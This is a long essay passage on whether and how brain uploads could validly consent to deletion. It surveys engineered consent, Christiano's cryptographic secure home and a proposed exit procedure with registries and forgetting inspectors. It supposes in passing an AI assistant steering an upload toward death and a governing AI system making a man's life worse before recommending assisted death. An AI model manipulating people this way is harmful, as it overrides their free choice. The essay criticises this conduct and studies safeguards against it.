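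Selection is harder to object to because the host does not alter any mind. Imagine that 10,000 people have their brains scanned, and ten of them agree to let the host delete them whenever it likes. The host runs 1,000 copies of each of the ten and leaves everyone else in storage. An inspector who questioned all 10,000 running uploads would find that every one consented, although 99.9 per cent of the people scanned had refused.

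qntm's short story *Lena* (2021), which Christiano cites as an example of what uploads might fear, is about this kind of selection. Most uploads in the story wake up in terror, and their operators have to manipulate them into working. One man's scan is popular with operators largely because he wakes up cheerful and cooperative. His good nature leads people to keep copying him for decades, which makes him miserable.

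Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, even minds as capable as a human adult. They worry especially about consent that somebody has engineered, and about an unusually compliant individual who copies itself until there is "an enormous exploited underclass". Both are engineered consent, which is agreement obtained by designing, editing or selecting the mind that gives it. MacAskill and Moorhouse foresee commercial reasons for engineering consent, because a company that owns digital minds will find it convenient if they say they like to serve.

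A sensible rule would be that a host cannot rely on consent it helped to produce. A defender of the host can object that nobody chooses the genes or upbringing that shape their wishes, and that if a wish were invalid whenever somebody else had caused it, hardly anyone could consent to anything. Bostrom and Shulman partly agree with this objection, since they think designing AIs to have particular motivations is not generally wrong. But a host that gives an upload a wish to die does so because it expects to gain when she acts on it, which is not true of most parents or teachers.

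Bostrom and Shulman also argue against creating any mind that will probably be miserable, whether or not it would endorse its own creation. This principle would rule out breeding uploads to tolerate terrible conditions, but not breeding them to be perfectly happy and to accept a scheduled deletion.

### Workers who accept deletion

Several writers think economic competition could produce large numbers of such uploads without anyone plotting against them. Shulman (2010) notes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that people work much better when rested and interested. A company could save a worker's state at her best, start a copy whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy when the job was done. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A company could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions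 of copies of the same person, use the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest.

These methods work only if the copies do not resist. Shulman calls a group of related uploads who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims a "superorganism". He expects that companies would keep adding copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. At that point, uploads who accepted deletion would need only a modest productivity advantage to price out those who wanted to stay alive. A country that forbade the practice might fall behind one that allowed it.

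The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that companies could get most of these gains through property, contracts and trade, without breeding uploads for loyalty. In his version, copies agree to the terms of their lives before they are created. Each starts with certain resources, and its life ends when it can no longer pay to keep running. Hanson concedes that such deals would select somewhat for people who accept them peacefully, though probably much less than Shulman's superorganisms would need.

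Hanson's arrangement requires less devotion than Shulman's, but it is not much better for a copy that changes its mind. Poverty is a clear form of structural pressure, and here it would end the copy's life automatically. Hanson points out that farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, but most governments now try to prevent such deaths, and few people would accept a contract signed years earlier as a reason to allow one.

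Hanson later described a society of uploads in his book *The Age of Em*, where most are temporary copies, deleted after a short task. He calls these copies "spurs", and one may exist for only a couple of hours of its own time, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book. Nick Bostrom made a similar forecast in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that investors could fill an economy with "voluntary slaves" by copying the most compliant workers, and that it would often be convenient to create a mind for one job and then end it. Hanson mostly describes what he expects to happen, while Bostrom warns that it could go badly wrong.

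Accepting deletion in advance is easier than accepting it when the time comes. A woman who agrees in the morning to make a copy of herself that will be deleted after two hours can picture going home that evening. The copy will remember picturing that too. When her two hours are up, the copy may still think the bargain was fair, or she may find that she badly wants to go home.

### Whether ending one copy is a death

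Whether the copy in this example dies depends on a disputed question about personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person from day to day. If so, the copy loses very little, since nearly everything that matters about her continues in the woman who goes home. Shulman reports Hanson's 1994 suggestion that if the host deletes an upload and starts a copy saved the night before, this might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of drinking.

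Someone who disagrees can accept that the two women are alike and still object that one of them stops having experiences. If the copy is afraid, the survival of somebody with the same childhood is little comfort. A twin's death is still a harm when the other twin survives, and greater similarity does not obviously change that.

Philosophers are divided on whether a person survives being replaced by a copy. Shulman cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer toward the view that she dies. As Shulman notes, the question was about a person and her successor, not two copies existing side by side. When David Bourget and David Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020, they added a question about replacing someone's brain with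 a digital emulation. A little over half of the respondents said the person would die, and a little over a quarter said she would survive.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list this among the questions society may have to face before it can answer them. Until then, the amount of life that would be lost is a reasonable guide. A copy that has run for two hours would lose two hours of memories, but after ten years she might have a partner and a career that the original never had, and even a follower of Parfit should regard her deletion as a serious loss.

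It would also be prudent to treat the deletion of any copy that objects as a death. The host would then have to keep every copy that changed its mind. If the copies really did accept their deletion, as the host claimed, hardly any would object and keeping them would cost almost nothing, which would answer any complaint that the rule makes temporary copies unaffordable. A host could still select even more compliant people to copy, so the rule would work best alongside limits on selection.

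An upload's wish to die cannot authorise anyone to delete another copy who wants to live, however alike they are. Her authority over saved states that nobody is running is less clear. Suppose two copies split five years ago and share a backup from before the split. One wants the backup destroyed so that nobody can bring her back, and the other wants it kept in case of an accident. The second copy could make a new backup of herself as she is now, and would then lose very little if the old one were destroyed.

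### Blocked exits

An upload might be unable to end its existence without help. Black (2021), in *Novel beings and assisted nonexistence*, considers how existing assisted-dying laws would apply to non-human intelligent beings, some of whom would have no access to their own "kill switch". The paper assumes that these beings have legal rights, which an upload might first have to win in court.

Black finds that today's assisted dying laws would exclude many digital minds. Oregon requires patients to perform the final act themselves, which a being could not do if its designers had withheld that ability. A minimum age of 18 would make little sense for a mind created as an adult three years ago. Requiring terminal illness would exclude someone who had lived for several human lifetimes and was tired of existing. The Netherlands does not require terminal illness, but the suffering must have a medical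 basis. Swiss law leaves more room because it bans assistance only when the motive is selfish, though that might prohibit a host from deleting an upload to save money.

Black's paper sets aside the requirement of an autonomous decision because it probably poses no special problem for these beings. This seems wrong for uploads, because rewinding and editing would make an autonomous decision harder to verify than any other condition in the law. If a legislature dropped the limits on age and illness, as Black considers, it would depend even more on the requirement of an autonomous decision.

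At the start of Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham wakes up as a Copy, the novel's word for an upload, and looks for the option that would let him stop. His flesh-and-blood original has disabled it, even though the two share the same memories and values. Earlier Copies of Durham had all chosen to stop, and the original wants to carry on with his experiments.

A less blatant host could pause the upload indefinitely and might say that it had respected her wish, since a paused mind feels nothing. If nobody ever resumed her, she would experience no difference between this and deletion. But the host could start her again in 200 years, when everyone who knew about her request was gone. For an indefinite pause to respect her wish, she would need a reliable guarantee that nobody else could end it.

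The same pause could protect someone whose consent was manufactured, because an investigator who discovered the 5,000 runs could bring her back. Deletion would ensure that nobody could restart an upload who had a settled wish to stop, but it would also make an engineered death irreversible. The two aims conflict here in a way that has no close parallel in the human cases, where nobody can restore a patient who died under pressure.

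A host could also delete the upload as she asked and then restore a backup from before she had thought of dying. The restored woman may want to live, and deleting her to honour the earlier decision would kill someone who never asked to die. No later remedy can put things right for both of them, so the restoration has to be prevented.

The host might repeat this many times with a profitable worker. If she works well for ten years before asking to stop, the host could run the same ten years ten times over a century. She would have asked to die ten times, but the records of each new run would begin with a willing employee and no request.

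### Terms signed by a dying person

Many people might first get the chance to become an upload when they are about to die. In Egan's novel, most Copies are of people who were very old or terminally ill, and 15 per cent of these choose to stop, usually within hours of waking. These figures are invented, but some people would plausibly discover only after being uploaded that they could not bear life as an upload.

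Suppose a man with two weeks to live signs up with a company that will scan his brain. The terms let the company keep backups, restore him after any "interruption of service", and refuse a request for deletion until he has paid for the scan. He has capacity and may even read them. But his only alternative is death, so by Ben Colburn's standard he may not be signing voluntarily.

A scanning company can fairly say it would not scan anyone if customers could choose to stop running before they had paid. A customer might also want to bind himself for a short time, in case he wakes up in a panic that will pass. These are decent reasons for a claim on his estate and perhaps for a brief delay, but not for keeping him running, since courts can already enforce debts without forcing people to stay alive.

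His signature should not settle the matter, whether or not the upload is the same person. If the upload is a different person, the dying man had no authority to sign away its right to exit. If it is the same person, the clause resembles a contract to become a slave, which courts will not enforce even if the person signed it willingly. A rule like Oregon's on wills and contracts could void any term that gave up the right to exit or allowed the upload to be restored afterwards, and leave the rest of the contract in place.

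### A right to leave permanently

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most direct proposal. Because it would be easy to restore a digital person from a saved copy, they suggest that "we might consider some kind of right to *permanently* exit certain conditions". They say this would mean prohibiting people from reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. Elsewhere they mention the option to be turned off as a possible right for digital people. They offer both ideas tentatively, for further research.

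The words "certain conditions" make the right broader than a right to die. An upload could use it to leave a cruel host and live somewhere else. Like some prisoners who ask to die, uploads may want this most. A host that offered only deletion would leave them to choose between misery and death. An upload who still asked to die after moving would be easier to believe, provided her new host had nothing to gain from her answer.

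The ban on reloading would need careful wording. A backup made before an upload asked to exit contains a person who has not yet objected to anything, so a host could claim that the ban did not cover it. A better rule would cover every saved state of someone who had permanently exited, including those from before the decision. This would harm nobody who was running, but it would stop an investigator from restoring someone whose consent the host had manufactured, unless the law made an exception.

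MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest minimum design standards for digital minds. A sentient one would have to be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and express a desire to leave its circumstances. Without these standards, a host could comply with the right to exit by building minds that never think of using it.

They do not want to give digital people as many rights as possible, since some rights could make it easier for AI systems to take over. The right to stop existing seems unlikely to add much to that danger, but the right to move could. An upload that could move to any computer in the world would be much harder to supervise than one that could choose only among a few approved hosts.

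A ban is also hard to enforce against a host that keeps its copies secret. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running such minds, including privately owned computers. People who value privacy will dislike this, and it might give a government the same power over uploads that the ban was meant to take away from hosts.

### Christiano's secure home

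Christiano asks whether an upload could rely on cryptography when she can't trust her host. His proposal begins with a private virtual home where she controls what she sees and hears, and whether she listens to anyone outside. She has tamper-proof storage, can hold encrypted conversations, and can pause herself for as long as she likes, including permanently.

The home's builders would protect it with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it but can't read its secrets. The program contains a secret key, and the host holds only an encrypted record of the upload's current state. When a message arrives, the program checks that the record is genuine, decrypts it, and runs the upload forward one step. It then encrypts and signs her new state and returns it. The program would reject any record the host had changed, so the host can't edit her goals or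 remove her ability to pause herself.

This does not prevent rewinding. An older record is just as genuine as the latest one, so the host could restore it and send a different message. Christiano proposes a small, tamper-resistant device that signs each message together with a number, then moves on to the next number. The upload's program accepts only a message signed with the number it expects. If she is at step 500, the device will only ever sign one message for that step. In the invented example, the host would get one attempt from that state instead of 5,000, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a yes.

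Christiano also describes a version with simpler devices, each holding two secrets and able to reveal only one. The host must commit to its next message and to a set of 100 fresh devices for the following step. The program converts these choices into a string of 100 ones and zeros that determines which secret each current device must reveal. A second message for the same step would almost certainly produce a different string, so at least one device would have to reveal both secrets, which it cannot do. He also sketches a quantum version that would not require a trusted manufacturer. It would need further research, but he gives the idea at least 85 per cent odds of working.

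Christiano puts the current slowdown from obfuscation closer to a factor of 10 billion than to a factor of ten. At 10 billion, a computer that could otherwise run an upload at normal speed would need about 317 years to give her one second of life. He suggests using faster encryption for most of the work and keeping the obfuscated part small. He would not be surprised if this reduced the total slowdown to a factor of two, but he also thinks a factor of ten or 10,000 is quite plausible.

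Even if protection only doubled the cost of running an upload, that upload could not compete with unprotected ones in the market Shulman describes, where wages barely cover the hardware. Christiano expects the technique to remain too expensive for most digital people, and hopes they will be able to feel secure for other reasons. A government could subsidise or require it, but the uploads in most danger would probably be those whose hosts were beyond any government's reach.

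The scheme also requires that no unprotected copy survive. Christiano's instructions include destroying any such copies, but he qualifies this step with "hopefully". The company would have the dying man's scan before anyone built a secure environment for him, and if it kept the scan, it could rewind that version as often as it liked. It could also train an ordinary AI system to imitate him, test arguments on the imitation, and use only the most persuasive one on him.

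Encryption also cannot make the host treat him well. He could block hostile messages, but the host would still carry every message from his friends and could stop delivering them. He would then be alone in a comfortable house, and might eventually choose to pause himself permanently. The program would carry out that decision even though the host had caused it by isolating him.

If he did pause himself, the counting device would keep the host from giving him a different future. The host could still restart him from an old record and replay the signed messages that followed, so that he lived through the same days and made the same decision again. The host would gain little from this, since it already had the results of his work. But Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, and on that view a cruel host could make him relive his worst week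 indefinitely.

Christiano acknowledges that the host can also kill an upload prematurely, because it owns the computer and can switch it off or erase the encrypted record. Backups elsewhere would help less than usual, because the protection against rewinding would stop a backup from accepting new messages until someone had replayed every signed message since the backup was made. If those messages were lost, the upload would be lost too. A host that wanted an upload dead would have no reason to manufacture the upload's consent unless someone outside was going to ask for it.

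## An exit procedure for uploads, step by step

Nobody has published a complete procedure for uploads to end their existence. The one below combines safeguards from human assisted dying with separate proposals about digital minds, and parts of it may be impossible to build. Caviola and Saad (2025) write in *Futures with Digital Minds* that they know of no government with a plan for conscious computer systems of any kind. The 67 experts they surveyed gave a median probability of 90 per cent that such systems are possible in principle, though the sample probably included too many people who already took the idea seriously.

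George Dvorsky's proposed list of rights for uploads, in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, includes a right not to be shut down against one's will but no right to be shut down on request. His "right of self-determination" might cover such a request, though a host could dispute that.

Suppose Ruth, an upload who has spent 60 years on one company's computers, wants to die. The company might want to get rid of her because she costs more than she earns, or keep her because she is profitable. An AI assistant she talks to every day might be steering her toward dying or toward staying alive. An independent public registry handles her request, and at the start it cannot know which of these is true.

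### Getting a message out

Ruth has to be able to reach the registry without the company's permission. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg has argued that uploads would need "I/O rights", or rights to communicate. He thinks these should extend to the world outside their simulation, because that world can affect theirs. Robin Hanson quotes and criticises this argument in *Random Rights Are Bad*. He compares compulsory rights for uploads to a law requiring food trucks to provide tablecloths and waiters, which would close the food trucks and leave diners with fewer choices.

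Hanson's objection is a good argument against expensive rights, but an occasional message costs almost nothing. He also accepts that there are good reasons to stop anyone from forcing uploads to live lives they did not choose. Without a channel to the outside, nobody would find out if this happened.

A hostile company could cut the connection, reply in Ruth's name, or erase her memory that the registry exists. The registry should therefore contact uploads itself, at random. If the company hosts 10,000 uploads and has cut off 50 of them, a registry that tries to reach 200 each month has a 64 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 50 in the first month, and will almost certainly pick one within a year. If an upload does not answer, the registry should treat the silence as grounds for an inspection, never as a request to die.

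Random contact fails if the company can forge the answers. Ruth could prevent this by signing her messages with a secret key, kept in the kind of tamper-proof storage that Christiano describes in *Secure homes for digital people*.

The assistant could misuse an open channel by reminding Ruth every evening that she can ask to die, or by offering to write the request for her. It would help if uploads used the same channel for everything, including complaints and requests to move to another host. Then the company could not infer from a message that Ruth was thinking about death, and the registry could tell her about the other options before she committed to anything.

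### A private interview somewhere else

The registry next moves Ruth to a computer that the company does not run. Christiano's design allows this, because an upload can authorise a copy of herself on one particular trusted device. The version at the company would pause as the new one started, so only one Ruth would be running. Ruth's safety there depends largely on whether the device is as secure as its maker claims. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, a blog post, points out that people have broken many kinds of secure hardware, and suggests open designs from several manufacturers.

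Moving her does not undo earlier pressure from the company, which may have coached her for years or threatened a friend who lives on the same computers. If she expects to go back after the interview, she has good reason to say whatever the company wants to hear, so she should stay on the registry's computer until the procedure ends and be free to move to a different host if she decides to live. The registry should be able to move the friend as well.

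Ruth's assistant does not attend the interview, but the assessors can read its conversations with her if she agrees. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people might need "guardian AIs" when they deal with extremely persuasive systems. In the years before any request, a guardian could usefully warn Ruth that an argument is misleading. In the interview, though, it would be one more adviser with influence over her, and a guardian supplied by the company would be worse than none.

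### An inspector who forgets what it saw

The assessors then judge Ruth's capacity much as they would judge a human patient's. They can learn less from her answers about whether her choice is voluntary, because she cannot know whether the company has edited her mind or rerun a conversation until she agreed. Any evidence of this is on the company's computers, which also hold its trade secrets and private information about its other uploads, so the company has a legitimate reason to refuse a search.

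Bostrom and Shulman propose using a digital mind as an inspector. It would have full access to the computers, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of everything else. Everyone affected could read its source code beforehand. In Ruth's case, the registry might let it answer only six yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone had altered her in the past ten years. Six answers can form only 64 different messages, so the inspector could reveal very little about a trade secret.

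Shulman's paper on superorganisms describes an earlier version of the idea, in which distrustful states that make a treaty each contribute members to a joint team of inspectors. A protective program would stop anyone from tampering with the inspectors, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public and too short to contain a code, and the team would regularly return to an earlier saved state. A team like this would be safer for Ruth than a single inspector, because the company would have to deceive or corrupt every member to hide what it had done.

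Whoever builds the inspector could hide a flaw in it. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem for AI systems that enforce treaties. One of their solutions is for the less skilled party to design the system and the more skilled party to examine it, since a less skilled designer is unlikely to hide a flaw that a more skilled examiner would miss. The registry would therefore write the inspector and the company would check it. This fails if the registry lacks the skill to write a good inspector.

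Forgetting makes the inspector's report hard to appeal. If the inspector reports that nobody edited Ruth but her friend is sure that somebody did, no one can ask the inspector what it looked at. It could leave an encrypted record that only a court can open, but this would give up some of the privacy that made the inspection acceptable. The inspector can also examine only the computers it knows about, so a clean report is good evidence about the company's declared machines but weak evidence about any copy of Ruth in another country.

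### Asking an earlier self

Suppose the inspector finds that the company weakened Ruth's attachment to her friends five years ago. She now says she doesn't miss them, has nothing to live for and doesn't mind the change.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could observe the effects of a later modification and approve or veto it. The registry could wake a version of Ruth saved six years ago, show her what happened, and ask whether she would have accepted the edit. She has the values Ruth had before the company interfered, so she is a much better judge of the edit than any version of Ruth it produced.

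But a veto could also trap Ruth. Suppose nobody had edited her, and over 300 years she had grown tired of living. A version from her first decade as an upload might be horrified and refuse, though it had not lived through the other 290 years and would not have to live through the next 290. Giving that version the decision would let a person's most hopeful period control the rest of her life, and a company that wanted Ruth's work would wake the most hopeful version it had.

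The earlier self should therefore have a say only over edits, not over the wish to die. If the earlier self rejects an edit the company made without consent, the assessors could undo it once, ask Ruth again, and follow her answer. The Declaration of Malta takes a similar approach to a hunger striker who may have refused treatment under pressure. Undoing the edit against Ruth's present wishes would still be an intrusion, and some people will think it worse than letting a company profit from what it did to her. If Ruth had asked for the edit herself, her current decision should stand.

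The registry would need its own saved states, taken at fixed dates, so that the company could not choose which version testified. That would make the registry dangerous, since anyone who broke into it could steal thousands of people. It could reduce the danger by splitting the keys among several organizations. It would also have to find a home for the earlier Ruth if she wanted to go on living.

### Waiting on two clocks

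A waiting period gives Ruth time to reconsider and other people time to investigate. For a human patient, the same 15 days serve both purposes. An upload might run much faster or slower than a human brain, so Ruth could experience much more or less than 15 days during a 15-day wait.

| Ruth's speed compared with a human's | 15 calendar days last, for her | 15 of her days last, on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
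| 1,000 times faster | About 41 years | About 22 minutes |
| The same | 15 days | 15 days |
| 1,000 times slower | About 22 minutes | About 41 years |

If the law counted the waiting period only in calendar days, a fast upload would experience a wait of decades, while a slow one would have less than half an hour to think. Counting only the days an upload experiences would give investigators just 22 minutes to examine a fast upload's case. A company that controlled an upload's speed could exploit either rule.

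Both clocks therefore need a minimum and a maximum. Say the law requires between 15 and 30 days on each. If the wait lasts T calendar days and Ruth's average speed is s times a human's, she experiences sT days. Both T and sT must be between 15 and 30, so s must be between one half and two. In effect, the law would make the registry run her at roughly human speed during the wait, whatever her normal speed.

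A fast upload whose program could not slow down could run in short bursts. At 1,000 times human speed, running for about 86 seconds each calendar day would give her one day of her own time. A slow upload is harder to help because she needs faster hardware. Hanson says the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so for an upload who usually runs at a thousandth of human speed, 15 days at human speed would cost as much as 41 years at her usual speed. A host that had to pay this might refuse to accept slow uploads, which is the effect Hanson warns about. A small levy on all hosts would spread the cost.

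The fifteen-day wait is Oregon's figure, and nobody knows how long uploads would need. In an online discussion about people who might live almost forever, one participant calculated that someone with a one-in-a-billion chance each minute of ending their life by accident or in a passing depression would do so after about 2,000 years on average. Another replied that the process could take 2,000 years to become irreversible, since hardly anyone would mistakenly want to die for that long.

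The reply is right that a long delay catches mistakes, but nearly all of the benefit comes early. If half of all passing wishes to die faded each month, only one in 4,096 would be left after a year. The remaining 1,999 years of a 2,000-year delay would protect very few people and force everyone with a settled wish to die to keep living. The participants were imagining lives so long that 2,000 years would be a trivial fraction, but a year of misery is no easier to bear because many more will follow. A delay this long would in effect block exit. It would also give a hostile host 2,000 years to make an upload change her mind.

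### The pause, the last question and deletion

If Ruth still wants to die after the wait, the registry pauses her. She experiences nothing while paused, and the registry can resume her later. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that death is always the irreversible stopping of experience and identity, but that an upload restored from a backup can have a "partial death", losing only its recent memories. A pause is milder than that because Ruth would keep all her memories.

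Pausing is an advantage over assisted dying for humans. A dying patient has to live through every extra week of scrutiny, so long procedures are cruel. Investigators could take a year over Ruth's case without adding to her suffering. The waiting period only has to test whether her wish lasts, so it can be fairly short, and the slower search for hidden copies and threats can happen during the pause. The assistant also can't persuade her of anything while she is paused.

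The company must not hold Ruth's paused copy, since it could restart her in secret. The pause would need a fixed end date, perhaps after one calendar year, and the registry should not be allowed to restart her early unless it found specific evidence that she had not chosen freely. The pause could still do some harm, because if Ruth wakes and decides to live, her friends will have had a year without her, or 1,000 years if they run 1,000 times faster than humans. She should be able to ask for a shorter pause, which the registry could grant once the main checks were complete.

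At the end, the registry wakes her and asks whether she still wants to die. Her answer is weak evidence that the wish has lasted, because no time has passed for her since she was last asked. The main reason to wake her is to tell her what the investigators found. She might learn that the company had rerun her conversations, or that a host with nothing to gain from her was offering her a home.

Another participant in the online discussion suggested letting people choose death only while calm, for example in an imaginary field of flowers, with all outside sensations switched off. This would ensure that nobody was tormenting Ruth when she answered. But it would not remove a fear of being sent back, and surroundings chosen by somebody else could also influence her, so she should choose the place herself. As in Oregon, she could withdraw her request at any time and in any manner. An unclear answer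 would also end the procedure.

If she confirms, the registry deletes her and requires the company to destroy every saved state, including those from before she asked. Investigators will have had the pause to check whether her consent was manufactured, so the law can ban reloading her without exception. The registry can't prove that no secret copy survives, but it can keep inspecting at random, and the law can make running such a copy a serious crime.

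### When reviewers miss a deadline

Without deadlines, the registry could block Ruth by doing nothing, so legislators have to set them and decide what happens if a reviewer is late. If exit proceeds by default, no official can hold her by neglecting her file, but a company that wants her dead would try to slow the review, for instance by handing over millions of pages of logs on the last afternoon. If life continues by default, a company that profits from her work can delay the review in the same way to keep her.

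Suppose 1,000 uploads ask to die, 50 of them under pressure, and reviewers miss the deadline in 100 cases at random. If the rule were to let exit proceed after a missed deadline, about five pressured people would die without a full check. If the rule were to keep the uploads running, about 95 people who had chosen freely would have to wait. But hosts would influence which cases ran late. They might delay all 50 pressured cases if late exits went ahead, and every profitable worker's case if they didn't.

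Reviews are likely to be late because the reviewers would probably include humans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that human thought and fixed institutional schedules will lag behind when technology speeds up everything else. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' notice. An upload running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience a month's delay as about 80 years.

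For uploads, pausing is a better default when a reviewer is late. Ruth can choose to pause on the registry's computer until the review is finished, so that she doesn't suffer through the delay or die without a review. The pause needs a time limit, because an indefinite one would be another way to refuse her. A second panel could take over the case with its own deadline of perhaps 90 days. If that panel also failed to decide, exit would proceed unless a judge had found specific evidence of pressure or incapacity.

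A company able to paralyse two panels could still get Ruth killed, which is a good reason to apply the final rule only to people whom independent assessors have already interviewed in private and found capable. If nobody outside the company has heard from her, a missed deadline should lead to an immediate inspection and never to her death.

Some uploads could not use this procedure because they cannot express a wish. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's argument that if it would be wrong to end the life of a brain-damaged human, it would be wrong to do the same to an equivalent upload. He points out that this could leave many emulated "patients" who use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Their lives continue by default. According to io9, he has also asked whether people should store such uploads indefinitely. Storage seems better than running them in misery or deleting them without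 a request, though someone else would still be making the decision.

### If the host controls every channel

The procedure assumes that Ruth can reach a real person outside the company. If the company controls everything she sees and hears, it can build a fake registry with sympathetic assessors and learn what she would tell the real ones. It could then use her answers to prepare the version of her that it shows to the real registry.

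| Step | If the company controls every channel | For a human governed by an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Request channel | Fails, because the company can reply in her name | Works through an office that people run |
| Private interview | Fails, because the outside computer may be fake | Works in a building the system does not run |
| Capacity and voluntariness check | May show capacity but not voluntariness | Works with outside assessors and the system's records |
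| Waiting period | Fails, because the company can change her speed or memories | Works, with only one clock |
| Reversible pause | She may be able to start it, but cannot be sure it will last | Has no equivalent |
| Final confirmation | Fails, because the company can ask until she agrees | Works if an outside clinician asks |
| Deletion | Nobody outside can verify it | Nobody can restore a person who has died |

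Christiano concedes that his defence against rewinding has the same weakness, writing that "the real critical ingredient is me trusting someone on the outside". He suggests that a trusted third party could approve each new message to an upload, in place of special hardware. Ruth would need a reliable way to recognise that party, such as a public key she stored before her brain was scanned. If the company supplied the key as well, she would be no safer.

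In Christiano's secure home, Ruth might still be able to pause herself permanently even if every message she received was false. This would make it much harder for the company to block her exit, but it would not protect her from pressure. Outsiders could help her only by getting physical access to the building and its computers.

Humans would be easier than uploads to protect from a governing AI system. In a town where one system allocates flats, runs the clinic and filters everyone's messages, that system could make a man's life steadily worse and then recommend an assisted death. But it could not restore him to an earlier state and try again, so a request he repeated over several weeks would mean more than Ruth's. He could also walk into a room with no screens and talk to an assessor from another town.

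The assessor must not depend on the system for the man's medical records or her appointment, and the forgetting inspector could examine what the system had said to him. The town could not pause him during the review. If the reviewers missed a deadline, his life would have to continue, and his case should pass to another panel within a day or two. The system should have no part in choosing that panel.
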